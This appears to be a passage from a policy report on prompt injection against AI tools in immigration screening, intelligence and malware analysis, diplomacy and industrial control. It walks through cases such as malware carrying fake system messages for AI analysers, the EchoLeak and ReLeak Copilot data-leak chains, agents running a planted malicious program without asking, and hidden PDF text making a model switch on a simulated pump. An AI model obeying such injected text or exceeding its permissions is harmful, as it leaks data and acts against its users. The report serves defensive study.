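where *q* is the chance for each. At *q* = 1% a state would need 69 applicants for an even chance, which is hardly practical. At the experts' 56% it would need two applicants for a chance of 81%. So a service could report a very low average rate and still be easy for the attacker it fears most to get past. The formula does treat the attempts as independent. If an officer found the text in one file, the service could search the others for it, so a careful state would vary the wording.

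### Honest applicants who look like attackers

Screening every file for injections would also harm some people. If a detector raised alarms and made mistakes as often as the main one in the résumé study, it would produce about 1,400 false alarms per million immigration files, or 14 for every altered outcome in the example. These would be tolerable if an alarm only prompted an officer to open the original document, but it would be a serious injustice if the service treated each alarm as evidence of fraud.

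Immigration files may well produce more false alarms than résumés because they contain so many scans. A searchable scan has an invisible layer of text behind the picture of the page, so a detector that looks for invisible text will find it in honest documents. If the scanning software has misread a word, the hidden layer will also differ from the visible page. Cozen O'Connor claims, without giving data, that USCIS already makes mistaken requests for evidence because AI reads hidden PDF layers.

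A detector can also mistake innocent wording for an injected instruction. An applicant might ask the officer to disregard an earlier letter that had the wrong date. A translator might turn a polite request into a blunt command. Asylum claimants often need to quote threats, and a threat that orders someone to stay silent could look like an instruction meant for the model.

Even when the detector correctly identifies injected text, its result doesn't show who put it there. The text may have come from an adviser's template, a paid translation or an enemy who supplied the document. Before accusing the applicant of deception, the service would need separate evidence that they knew about the text.

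US practice already gives some applicants a right to answer. USCIS's *Derogatory Information* (2025) cites *Zerezghi v. USCIS*, a 2020 appeals court ruling on petitions for relatives. Under that ruling, when USCIS plans to refuse a petition over damaging information the petitioner doesn't know about, it should give the petitioner "specific, rebuttable details" or the underlying document. A notice that software had found an anomaly would not meet that standard. An applicant would need the extracted text, its place in the document, an image of the page and an explanation of how the text affected the case. The service could keep its detection settings secret to avoid helping attackers, but it could not fairly withhold the text.

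The notice would also have to come early. Fredrikson (2026) reports that since August 2026, USCIS has said it can refuse an application without first asking for more evidence if required initial documents are missing. If a filter quarantined a bank statement and the case system then recorded it as missing, the applicant could be refused without learning that the filter had flagged it. Telling the applicant as soon as the filter removes a document would avoid this.

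Appeal rights are less consistent. Federal policy requires an appeal process for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. In January DHS decided that 46 of its AI uses that were presumed high-impact were not, mostly because the tools only supported a decision. An agency could use the same argument to exempt an injection detector.

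Claimants in Britain face an earlier obstacle, because the Home Office does not tell them that it used AI on their claim, and they cannot see the summary or correct it. A claimant who argued on appeal that planted or misread text had skewed the summary would need the Home Office to have kept and disclosed the version the caseworker saw. The appeal may also involve another model. Immigration judges have had training in a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot that produces case outlines and summaries, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. A judge deciding whether hidden text had misled the first model would have to work from the original documents, because the same text could mislead the second.

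## How could injected text mislead intelligence and malware analysts?

Intelligence and malware analysts have to read what an adversary wrote. Intelligence analysts work through intercepted messages, captured files and foreign media, while malware analysts take hostile software apart to find out what it does and who made it.

Intelligence and malware analysts have started using LLMs to get through material faster. No case of prompt injection misleading an intelligence agency appears to be public, so the argument for that risk rests on how the tools work. The evidence is better for malware analysis, because malware writers have already put text aimed at AI tools into their programs and researchers have attacked such tools in tests.

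### What the agencies use LLMs for

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said analysts would get AI "coworkers" inside the software they already use. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that these tools will help draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's analytic standards. They will also sort incoming material and flag trends for analysts to review. Ellis said the tools would not do the analysts' thinking, but deciding which reports an analyst sees is a large part of it.

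The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, including translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency has produced its first intelligence report written entirely by AI, and that it aims to put AI coworkers into every analytic platform within two years. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

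OSIRIS, another CIA tool, is probably the easiest to reach with injected text. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes how it uses LLMs to summarise open-source material, such as news and social media, and has a chatbot for analysts' questions. Anyone who can publish a post can write text that such a tool might process.

*How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 also directed the agencies to buy AI faster, and that the National Security Agency planned a new AI centre that would reach full capacity in January 2027. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that a "risk-free approach" to new technology does not exist and that the agency has to move fast, according to *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He is right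 about the risk, and few agencies would delay adopting AI until prompt injection is solved, since it may never be.

The stakes are even higher in military targeting. The US military has used its Maven system for tasks that include targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that such reliance on AI makes corrupting an enemy's data a military strategy. That strategy is much broader than prompt injection, and no source links injection to any strike.

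### How the text would get there

*AI and Expertise*, an article by a CIA counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, defines intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers can't sit in on another government's meetings, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe the world and interpret it for them. An LLM adds another delegation, from the analyst to the model.

A visa officer who doubts a summary can open the file. An intelligence analyst can do the same for a report that the software has flagged, but agencies collect far more than their staff can read. If injected text keeps the software from flagging a report, the analyst doesn't see it and so has no reason to check it.

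Some kinds of material carry injected text better than others. A captured hard drive or leaked document arrives as a file, with any hidden text intact. Public posts are easy to write, though one post may get lost among millions. To inject text through intercepted messages, an adversary must either suspect that someone is listening or add the text to all its messages as a precaution. An officer who writes up a conversation with a source would notice a command meant for a machine, but might not notice one inside documents the source hands over. Satellite photographs contain little text.

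### Why a classified network does not solve the problem

Intelligence agencies keep their secrets on networks separated from the internet. In November 2026 hackers breached an unclassified system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A person familiar with the matter told DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, that the disruption did not affect classified systems. Nobody has reported that injection played a part. The separation seems to have kept the intruders out of classified systems. But it doesn't block injected text in collected material, because the agency itself copies that material onto the secure network for its analysts to use.

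Two models of computer security from the 1970s make the gap clear. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote theirs to protect secrecy. It gives each person or program *s* a clearance L(*s*) and each document *o* a classification L(*o*), and sets two rules:

- *s* may read *o* only if L(*s*) ≥ L(*o*)
- *s* may write to *o* only if L(*s*) ≤ L(*o*)

The first rule keeps uncleared readers away from secrets. The second stops a cleared program, even a malicious one, from copying top-secret text into an unclassified file, so secrets can move to higher classification levels but not lower ones.

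Kenneth Biba's model protects integrity, meaning how far people can rely on a piece of information. It replaces the secrecy levels with integrity levels, I, and reverses both inequalities:

- *s* may read *o* only if I(*s*) ≤ I(*o*)
- *s* may write to *o* only if I(*s*) ≥ I(*o*)

Under these rules, unreliable data can never influence reliable work.

An LLM on a top-secret network might summarise a foreign social media post. Bell–LaPadula allows this, because a program with a high clearance may read unclassified text. If the post contains an instruction to send secrets out, the rule against writing to a lower classification level still protects them. Biba forbids the LLM to process the post at all, because a stranger wrote it and the LLM helps prepare assessments that a president may act on.

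An intelligence agency can't follow the Biba integrity model, which bars less trusted information from influencing more trusted information, because its purpose is to turn unreliable material into something more reliable. Before LLMs, this was tolerable because a trained analyst read the doubtful material, judged it and took responsibility for the result. An LLM that can't dependably separate data from instructions is poorly suited to that role.

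Biba also described a looser policy, the low-water mark. A program may read unreliable material, but its integrity level then falls to that of the material, and so does the level of anything it writes afterwards. For an LLM, this means that a summary deserves no more trust than the least trusted document in the prompt. Labelling summaries this way seems sensible, but nearly all of them would get the lowest grade. Analysts who took the label seriously would have to go back to the originals, losing much of the time the summaries had saved.

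An isolated network therefore makes it harder for a hijacked model to leak secrets, but it doesn't stop the model from writing a slanted summary. Secrets could still leak through the less classified versions of reports that agencies often write for allies. If a hijacked model drafted one, it could include a detail from the secret version, and the person approving the release would have to catch it.

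Isolation deprives attackers of feedback. They can't see the summary, so they have to test their text on commercial models and hope the agency's model behaves similarly. Ellis wants the CIA to use several vendors so that no one company can restrict its work, and that variety would also make it harder for attackers to predict how the agency's model will respond. How much harder depends on how well an attack written for one model works on others.

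### Malware with text for AI tools

In June 2026 SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, published *macOS.Gaslight*, about a malicious program for Apple computers. Gaslight can steal browser data and stored passwords, and it gives its operator remote control of the machine. SentinelLABS assesses "with high confidence" that it belongs to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

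The program contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes of text. Some report that an access token has expired, that the computer has run out of memory or disk space, or that operations keep failing. Others give false warnings about injection flaws. The markers around these messages imitate the ones an AI analysis tool might put around a sample, so that the model would mistake the messages for reports from its own software. This is an attempt to exploit the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. SentinelLABS thinks the aim was to make the tool abandon, cut short or refuse the analysis.

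SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and reported no evidence that the messages fooled any tool. Conventional scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, still failed to detect the sample about a month after someone uploaded it. The fake messages probably didn't cause this, because such scanners mostly search for known patterns and don't follow instructions.

SentinelLABS also lists three earlier cases. In 2025 the security firm Check Point described a Windows program, apparently a proof of concept, that contained a single instruction aimed at AI-based detectors. Another firm, Socket, found Hades, malicious code that opens with a fake injection header. The leaked code of Shai-Hulud contained a string meant to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from analysing it. Each of these used one block of text, so Gaslight's long series of messages is more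 elaborate.

A tool that stops working is easier to notice than one that gives a wrong answer. But a team that processes thousands of samples may assume an occasional failure is a glitch, and Gaslight's messages imitate glitches. If the team then moves the file to the back of the queue, the attackers gain time on the machines they have already infected.

Malware analysis also informs intelligence, because governments use it to work out which state was behind an attack. An attacker could put text in a sample to steer a model towards the wrong culprit. None of the cases SentinelLABS describes involved this.

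### AI tools that can run commands

Fake messages like Gaslight's can only spoil the analysis. If the tool is an agent that can run commands, injected text could also give the attacker control of the analyst's computer.

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf showed this in July 2026 with an attack they called "Friendly Fire", described in the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*. They took a copy of geopy, a free software library for looking up map coordinates, and added a malicious program disguised as a security checker. They also added harmless source code, supposedly the program's own, and a note in the documentation recommending the checker. Then they asked AI agents to test the library's security.

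The agents were Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each was in a mode where a classifier approves commands that seem safe and consults the user only about the others. With all four models, the agent ran the malicious program without asking the user. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noted that the program did not match its supposed source code but ran it anyway. When Milanov and Khlaaf asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any injections, neither found them.

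The attack is also relevant to the CIA's plan to use several vendors. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote it for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models, one of them from a different company. Four models are a small sample, but switching among them would not have prevented the attack.

Milanov and Khlaaf say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no success rate. The Hacker News (2026) points out that users had to switch on the automatic modes and that nobody has reported the attack outside the laboratory. The test ended once the program had run, so it does not show how much further an intruder could have got. Cruder attempts can fail. When the maintainer of a real software library planted a blunt instruction to delete code, Claude Code detected and stopped it, although some other agents did not.

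The AI Now Institute told both companies about its findings and offered to help reproduce them, although the companies' policies for reporting security flaws do not cover this kind of attack. The institute believes no model update can fix the weakness and advises against using agents for national security work.

Anthropic has since published a much more favourable result. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Friendly Fire had succeeded against Sonnet 5, so either the software had improved within weeks or the 72 scenarios were easier to resist.

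By late August Anthropic had made auto mode the default, and the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on it that he said worked 80% of the time with Opus 5. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, adds that in a few cases auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful code. Rehberger designed his attack around the defence, as a hostile intelligence service would. A perfect score on prepared scenarios is weak evidence that a defence would stop that kind of attacker.

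Security agents can also pick up injected text from the systems they examine. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) describes a test of this on CAI, an agent that searches other computers for weaknesses. The researchers had CAI inspect a web server they controlled, which returned a page with text presented as a newly found vulnerability. CAI treated the text as its own finding and prepared to run the command in it. The researchers stopped it there because the command would have given the server's owner control of the tester's computer.

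Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91%) succeeded, in about 20 seconds on average. CAI already put a label around web pages with an instruction to treat them as data, but this evidently did not help. They suspect the label made the text seem more trustworthy, though they did not measure this.

Mayoral-Vilches, who works on CAI at its maker, Alias Robotics, developed the fix with Rynning, who had reported the flaw to the project. They ran the agent in an isolated environment and added filters for incoming text, new files and outgoing commands. After that, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. But some of the filters search for phrases and code patterns from those same attacks, so they were likely to catch them. Both researchers call the protection fragile.

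An intelligence service would have more to lose than a commercial tester. If it sent an AI agent to probe an adversary's server, the server's owner might gain access to the service's computer and learn who was probing. One version of the attack got CAI to send its settings, including an access key, to the server. This danger arises only with AI agents, but Ellis expects the CIA to have teams of them.

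### What is new compared with planted documents

Intelligence services deceived one another long before computers. In 1943 British intelligence dressed a corpse as a Royal Marines officer and let it wash up in Spain with letters suggesting that the Allies would land in Greece, when they were about to invade Sicily. Malware authors have planted false clues too. The software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces copied from North Korean malware, although the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

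Those deceptions had to convince a person, who could read the letter or study the code and grow suspicious. Researchers exposed the Olympic forgery by noticing that the copied traces did not fit the rest of the program. Hidden instructions don't have to convince the analyst, who may see only the finished summary.

Injection is also easier to repeat than forgery. A good forgery takes weeks and has to suit its victim, whereas a paragraph written for an AI tool can go into a thousand posts with little effort. Two experienced analysts may disagree about a document, and one sceptic can be enough to stop it. But if a whole agency uses one model, every copy has the same weakness, so asking a second copy for its opinion adds little. The CIA plans to have AI both draft judgments and check drafts against the agency's standards, and the same injected text could affect both steps.

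Injecting instructions carries a risk for an adversary that forgery does not. An instruction to ignore a certain factory shows that someone wanted to deceive the reader and suggests which factory matters, whereas a false letter can pass for an honest mistake. An intelligence service that found the instruction could learn more from the attempt than from the document. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that fabricators, sources who invent their information, may use AI. A fabricator could also combine the two methods by adding hidden text to an invented document, which might fool both the analyst and the analyst's tool.

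Analysts' main traditional protection is corroboration. They grade their sources, ask how each one could know what it reports, and hesitate to rely on a claim that only one source supports. This also protects against a summary corrupted by injected text, as long as the sources reach the analyst separately. If one model summarises them all in a single prompt, text in one report can affect what the model writes about the others.

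Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an adversary has a 10% chance of corrupting any one source, independently of the rest, and that a hidden instruction skews a combined summary 20% of the time. With *k* sources, the chances of deceiving the analyst are:

- if the analyst reads the sources separately and all of them must be corrupt: 0.1ᵏ
- if a model summarises them together and one corrupt source is enough: (1 − 0.9ᵏ) × 0.2

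| Sources | Read separately | Summarised together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.4% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 13% |

The calculation overstates how reliable the traditional method is, because analysts sometimes accept a claim that only two of three sources support, and sources often repeat one another. But it is right that extra sources protect an analyst who reads them separately, and that each source added to a shared prompt gives the adversary another place to inject text.

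Summarising each report in its own prompt would keep a corrupt report from affecting the summaries of the others, and the analyst could then compare them. But comparing takes time, and some in the profession want to work faster. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes using AI to run collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time. A slanted summary could then reach a policymaker before a second source arrived to contradict it.

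## What could prompt injection do to diplomatic reporting and negotiation?

Diplomats read other governments' statements, letters and drafts, then report on them to colleagues, most of whom never see the originals. An LLM that helps with this work processes text from people with a strong interest in what the report says. Nobody has publicly reported a prompt injection attack on a foreign ministry, so the risk is inferred from how ministries use these tools and from flaws that researchers have found in a commercial office assistant.

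### StateChat

The US State Department has the best-documented system. Its diplomats send formal written reports, called cables, from their posts. Department staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal body that helped pay for the department's AI. To write cables, staff go through news reports, trade analyses and diplomatic communications, and much of this material is written by outsiders.

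The US State Department launched its chatbot, StateChat, in 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and had reached 98% of American diplomatic posts, MeriTalk reports. It can translate, summarise, help with drafting and answer questions about the department's rules. According to the *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), StateChat is authorised to draw on unclassified cables, shared files and internal reports.

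Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) names Palantir and Microsoft as suppliers of StateChat's technology. In March 2026, StateChat switched from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 after President Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that a department memo said the new model would serve "for now". The switch was unrelated to prompt injection, but any tests of how well Claude resisted injected text are weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 would. Potential attackers could also learn from the news coverage which commercial model to practise on.

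The State Department also wants AI agents. In September 2025 its chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, gave the example of a chatbot that would submit an employee's leave request in a separate system (Defense One's *State Department CIO hopes agentic AI can help employees*). In April 2026 the department was still exploring the idea, and its acting AI chief said it would not let agents make foreign policy decisions, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). A $17.3 million project began in July. According to Will's *New TMF investments* (2026), it covers help-desk work, research and scenario planning, and will let employees build their own agents. The department promises that a person will review every automated decision.

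*AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) describes a tool at Britain's Foreign Office in which an LLM drafts replies to routine consular messages, such as those about lost passports, and officers approve or edit the drafts. Anyone with an email address can send the tool a message. An injected instruction could produce a wrong reply, though that reply would usually go to the person who planted the instruction.

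### From a foreign statement to a briefing

Suppose a foreign ministry publishes a long statement on a border dispute. An American embassy officer pastes it into a chatbot and asks for the main points. Text in the statement leads the model to stress an offer of talks and play down a new territorial claim. The officer uses the summary in a cable. A week later, someone in Washington asks an AI tool to combine forty cables into a briefing for a senior official, and the briefing omits the territorial claim.

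Each step is already plausible. *Leading from the Edge* (Kruchoski, 2026) describes an officer who did several days' work in an afternoon by using three AI systems to analyse reactions to a major speech, synthesise cables and draft recommendations.

The injected text is probably gone by the time of the briefing. The cable contains ordinary prose by an American diplomat, so a filter searching for hidden instructions would find nothing. It would also not be marked as untrusted input for the second model. As with slanted intelligence summaries, the reader would have to check the original to find the omission.

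A prompt injection could alter the meaning of a diplomatic report with a very small change. The diplomat Pérez-Hernández explains in *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* that "took note of" is neutral in diplomatic drafting, while "welcomed" implies endorsement. If a model replaced one with the other, its report would indicate a shift in policy that never happened. Cutting can do as much harm as rewording. In 1870 Bismarck shortened a telegram about a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador so that it read like a snub, and France declared war within a week.

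An ordinary error by an AI tool would look much like the effect of a prompt injection. An expert interviewed in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) expects AI tools to give too little weight to some points because of where they appear in a document.

Hiding instructions in a public statement is risky for the ministry that publishes it. Journalists and other governments also read the statement, and if one of them found hidden white text on the ministry's own website, the ministry could hardly deny responsibility. An emailed draft is less risky because it reaches fewer people, and the sender can tailor it to one delegation. Visible wording written to steer a model would be safer still for the sender, who could defend it as emphasis.

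Some propagandists may already be writing for AI tools to read. Slunkin cites a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. NewsGuard chose claims the network was promoting, so the rate doesn't apply to questions in general. The network's articles are disinformation and need no hidden instructions, but the test shows that text placed on the web can shape AI tools' answers.

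Embassies have some protection that a visa office lacks, because their staff know the country, talk to its officials and often read the original statements themselves. They would probably soon notice a false summary of a major speech. The risk is greater for the hundreds of minor texts that nobody at the post has time to read.

### From an email to a confidential file

An office assistant that searches its user's mail and files can become a confused deputy if it also processes email from outsiders.

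EchoLeak, a flaw that the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, worked this way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describe a chain of failures:

1. An attacker sent the victim an email containing injected instructions, and Microsoft's injection filter missed them.
2. The victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot retrieved the email as background, along with internal material the victim was entitled to see.
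3. The model followed the email's instructions and put some of that material into a web address.
4. The safeguard that should have removed such addresses missed it, and the software contacted the address automatically, as if to load an image. The request carried the data to the attacker.

The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and knew of no attack on a customer, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

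The fix did not end the problem. Researchers have since reported more ways to get data out of Copilot.

| Flaw | Product | What the victim had to do | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click a link to a real Microsoft address | June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | Open a crafted link | August 2026 |
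| ReLeak (three attacks) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | December 2026 |

The Next Web reports that SearchLeak could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. Sources disagree about whether CoSnitch, the August flaw, affected Copilot's business product. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists that product among those affected. The United Nations University (UNU), in a more detailed account, says the flaw affected only the consumer version. The security company Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 18 August 2026.

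UNU also describes how a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's stored memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions remained after the user changed passwords or devices, and could slant later answers. A flaw limited to consumer accounts still matters to a foreign ministry, because some diplomats use such accounts. The Foreign Service Journal argues that the real security risk comes from work on personal devices and consumer accounts when official tools are inadequate.

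*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes the closest case to the original EchoLeak, a set of three attacks that begin with an email and need no click. They sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, and Microsoft fixed the last of them on 15 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). One attack got past a block on outgoing traffic that Microsoft said in its documentation was in place. The researchers knew of no real-world use of any of the three.

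No source links these flaws to a breach of a foreign ministry, but a ministry would face similar risks if its assistant combined outside email with internal papers. For example, a foreign delegation could send a routine message about the timetable for talks. When the desk officer later asked the assistant about those talks, it might retrieve both the message and the ministry's negotiating instructions.

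StateChat looks less exposed than that because the playbook describes a closed environment, which should leave injected text few ways to send data out. Agents that send messages and work across several systems would add more. The promised human review may not help much, because in EchoLeak the data left while Copilot was answering a question, before there was any decision for a person to review.

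### When AI negotiates

Slunkin suggests that diplomats could prepare for talks by having an AI system play the other side, based on that side's past positions and official statements. Because the other side writes those statements, it could include text that makes the simulated negotiator seem more stubborn than the real one. The diplomats might then lower their demands before the talks begin.

In direct bargaining, every message from the other side is untrusted input that a negotiator can't ignore. The best evidence comes from a competition run by MIT researchers and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025). Entrants from around the world wrote and refined instructions for AI negotiating agents. The researchers then set the agents against one another in more than 180,000 negotiations across several scenarios.

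In the AI negotiation competition studied by Vaccaro and colleagues, warm agents did better on all the main measures, including reaching deals, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. Some entrants tried to manipulate the opposing model, and the paper lists prompt injection among the AI-specific tactics observed, alongside step-by-step reasoning and strategic concealment. So people used injection even when far less was at stake than in a trade treaty. We can't tell from the competition how often it would work against an agent that a foreign ministry had hardened against it.

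An agent's most valuable secret is usually its limit, the worst deal its side would accept. In an invented negotiation over an export quota, the exporter will accept no less than 60,000 tonnes and the importer will allow up to 100,000. If injected text makes the exporter's agent reveal its limit, the importer can hold out for 61,000 tonnes, which is 19,000 less than the 80,000 an even split would give.

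Conventional software could reject any offer below 60,000, but it would let 61,000 through. The exporter would be safer if it never gave the agent the true limit, because the agent could not then reveal it. The exporter could tell the agent to stop at 75,000 and require an official to authorise anything lower, though this would slow the talks and might lose some deals.

No state has publicly let an AI agent settle the terms of an agreement. The State Department bans AI agents from making foreign policy decisions, which would presumably rule that out, but the ban would not stop staff from using AI to suggest concessions.

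### Espionage, deception or interference?

No source settles how international law treats planted text, and no international court appears to have considered the question. The answer probably depends on what the text does.

Using injected text to extract confidential papers most resembles espionage, which international law does not generally prohibit in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study of the law on cyber operations, concludes that spying is not unlawful in itself, although the method may be. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects an embassy's archives and official correspondence. That would help an embassy whose AI assistant leaked papers to the host government more than a ministry that lost files at home.

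A slanted summary looks more like deception. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can challenge its consent to a treaty if another negotiating state's fraud led it to agree. The law mostly tolerates bluffing in negotiations, but a hidden instruction in a draft seems closer to fraud. The victim would still have to explain why a false summary mattered when its negotiators had the full text.

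The same convention allows a state to plead a mistake about the facts, but not if the state contributed to the mistake or had reason to suspect it. After years of public warnings about prompt injection, a ministry that relied on an unchecked summary could struggle to meet that condition.

Interference is the hardest label to apply to prompt injection. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention, and a misleading summary doesn't coerce anyone. The *Tallinn Manual* suggests that altering data in a way that disrupts another state's diplomacy could violate its sovereignty. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty creates a separate rule, and Britain has said it does not. Planted text might not alter the victim's data anyway, since the victim's own software brings it in.

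A government caught planting text could also use Elliott's excuse from the Connecticut case and say it was only checking whether anyone was reading its letters.

### Can a state take back what its AI sent?

If injected text made a ministry's AI agent email another government to accept a disputed clause, the email would almost certainly not create a treaty. Under the law of treaties, an act by someone without authority to represent the state has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it, and states do not give AI agents that authority.

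It is less clear whether a message sent in the foreign minister's name would bind the state. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that public statements by French leaders bound France because France had intended them to. An injected message lacks that intention, but its recipient cannot tell. Even if the promise did not bind the state, the state might be liable for harm the message caused. Under the usual rules of state responsibility, a state answers for its officials' conduct even when they exceed their instructions. Those rules concern people and institutions, and it is unsettled whether they extend to a hijacked agent.

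A quick denial may not be enough. In May 2017 hackers put false remarks by Qatar's emir on the website of its state news agency. Qatar disowned them within hours, but Saudi and Emirati media kept treating them as real, and four Arab states cut ties with Qatar in June. Those states had older grievances, so a more convincing denial might have changed little.

Digital signatures would have a similar weakness, because they can show that a message came from the ministry's system, but a hijacked agent inside that system could sign a message too. To prove that an injection caused the message, the ministry would have to disclose the agent's full input, which might include confidential papers.

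The other government might also suspect that the ministry had meant what it sent and was now blaming the software. A ministry could reduce that suspicion by announcing beforehand that no message is binding until a named official confirms it through a separate channel. Pérez-Hernández points out that diplomats sign their cables, and argues that institutions must state who is responsible when AI-assisted analysis proves wrong.

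## Could injected text disrupt power, water and other infrastructure?

Power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. An attacker who controls OT can cut off a town's electricity or water. No public report describes a prompt injection that reached real equipment, but researchers have demonstrated parts of such an attack in tests, mostly on simulated plants.

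Attackers often have easier ways into infrastructure than prompt injection. In August 2026 the NSA, the FBI and other US agencies warned of a campaign against Siemens controllers, which run pumps in the energy, water and farming industries. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that the hackers looked for controllers exposed to the internet and used AI to write their attack scripts. They were not targeting AI systems. Someone who can connect directly to a pump's controller doesn't need to trick an LLM. Injection matters more at sites that block such direct connections but give an LLM access to both outside text and the plant.

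### Where LLMs sit in a plant

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts computers and devices into levels by how close they are to the physical process. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries used the model to show where AI fits, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

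| Level | What it contains | Typical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems for planning, purchasing and analysis | LLMs and agents |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Archives of plant data, production management | Models that predict when equipment needs maintenance |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and control software | Models that detect early signs of faults |
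| 1: local controllers | Small computers that run one machine or process | Lightweight models that classify readings |
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | None, but the sensors supply data for training |

Most of the models at levels 0 to 3 process numbers, so an attacker can falsify a vibration reading but can't put a written instruction in it. LLMs mostly run at levels 4 and 5, where emails, suppliers' documents and work orders arrive from outside. Injected text therefore tends to enter at the levels furthest from the equipment.

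Injected text can affect the equipment if the LLM has a tool that sends commands to the control software, or if a person follows the LLM's advice.

The agencies' table describes common practice and doesn't forbid anything. CISA also reports that equipment makers are building AI into their devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work. If more of that AI consists of LLMs, outside text will have a more direct path to the equipment.

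### From a salary request to a pump

In July 2025, *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger veganmosfet, demonstrated the route through a tool. The test used Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's desktop app, with an open-source connector that lets the model read and change settings in Siemens WinCC, a program operators use to supervise and control a plant. The connector was real, but veganmosfet had replaced WinCC with a simple mock-up, and no real pump was connected.

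The attack arrived in a PDF attached to an email. A person would see a request for a higher salary, but the PDF also contained instructions for the AI in small white type. When veganmosfet asked for a summary, Claude summarised the request correctly but also called the tool that changes settings, to switch on the pump. The app can ask the user to approve each call, but in this scenario the engineer had tired of the approval requests and had already clicked "always accept".

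The damage to several machines in the blog post's story is fictional. The test shows that text in an email could make this model try to change a control setting, though veganmosfet doesn't report how many attempts it took. The connector had no bug to fix. Claude was a confused deputy, meaning that the email's sender, who had no permission to control the pump, could exploit Claude's permission to do so.

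That November, veganmosfet tried a similar attack on six models in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*. This time the instructions were invisible text on a web page, and the agent was a home-made program that never asked for permission. The control system was again a mock-up. All six models switched on the simulated pump, even though the tool's description warned that it controlled real industrial equipment.

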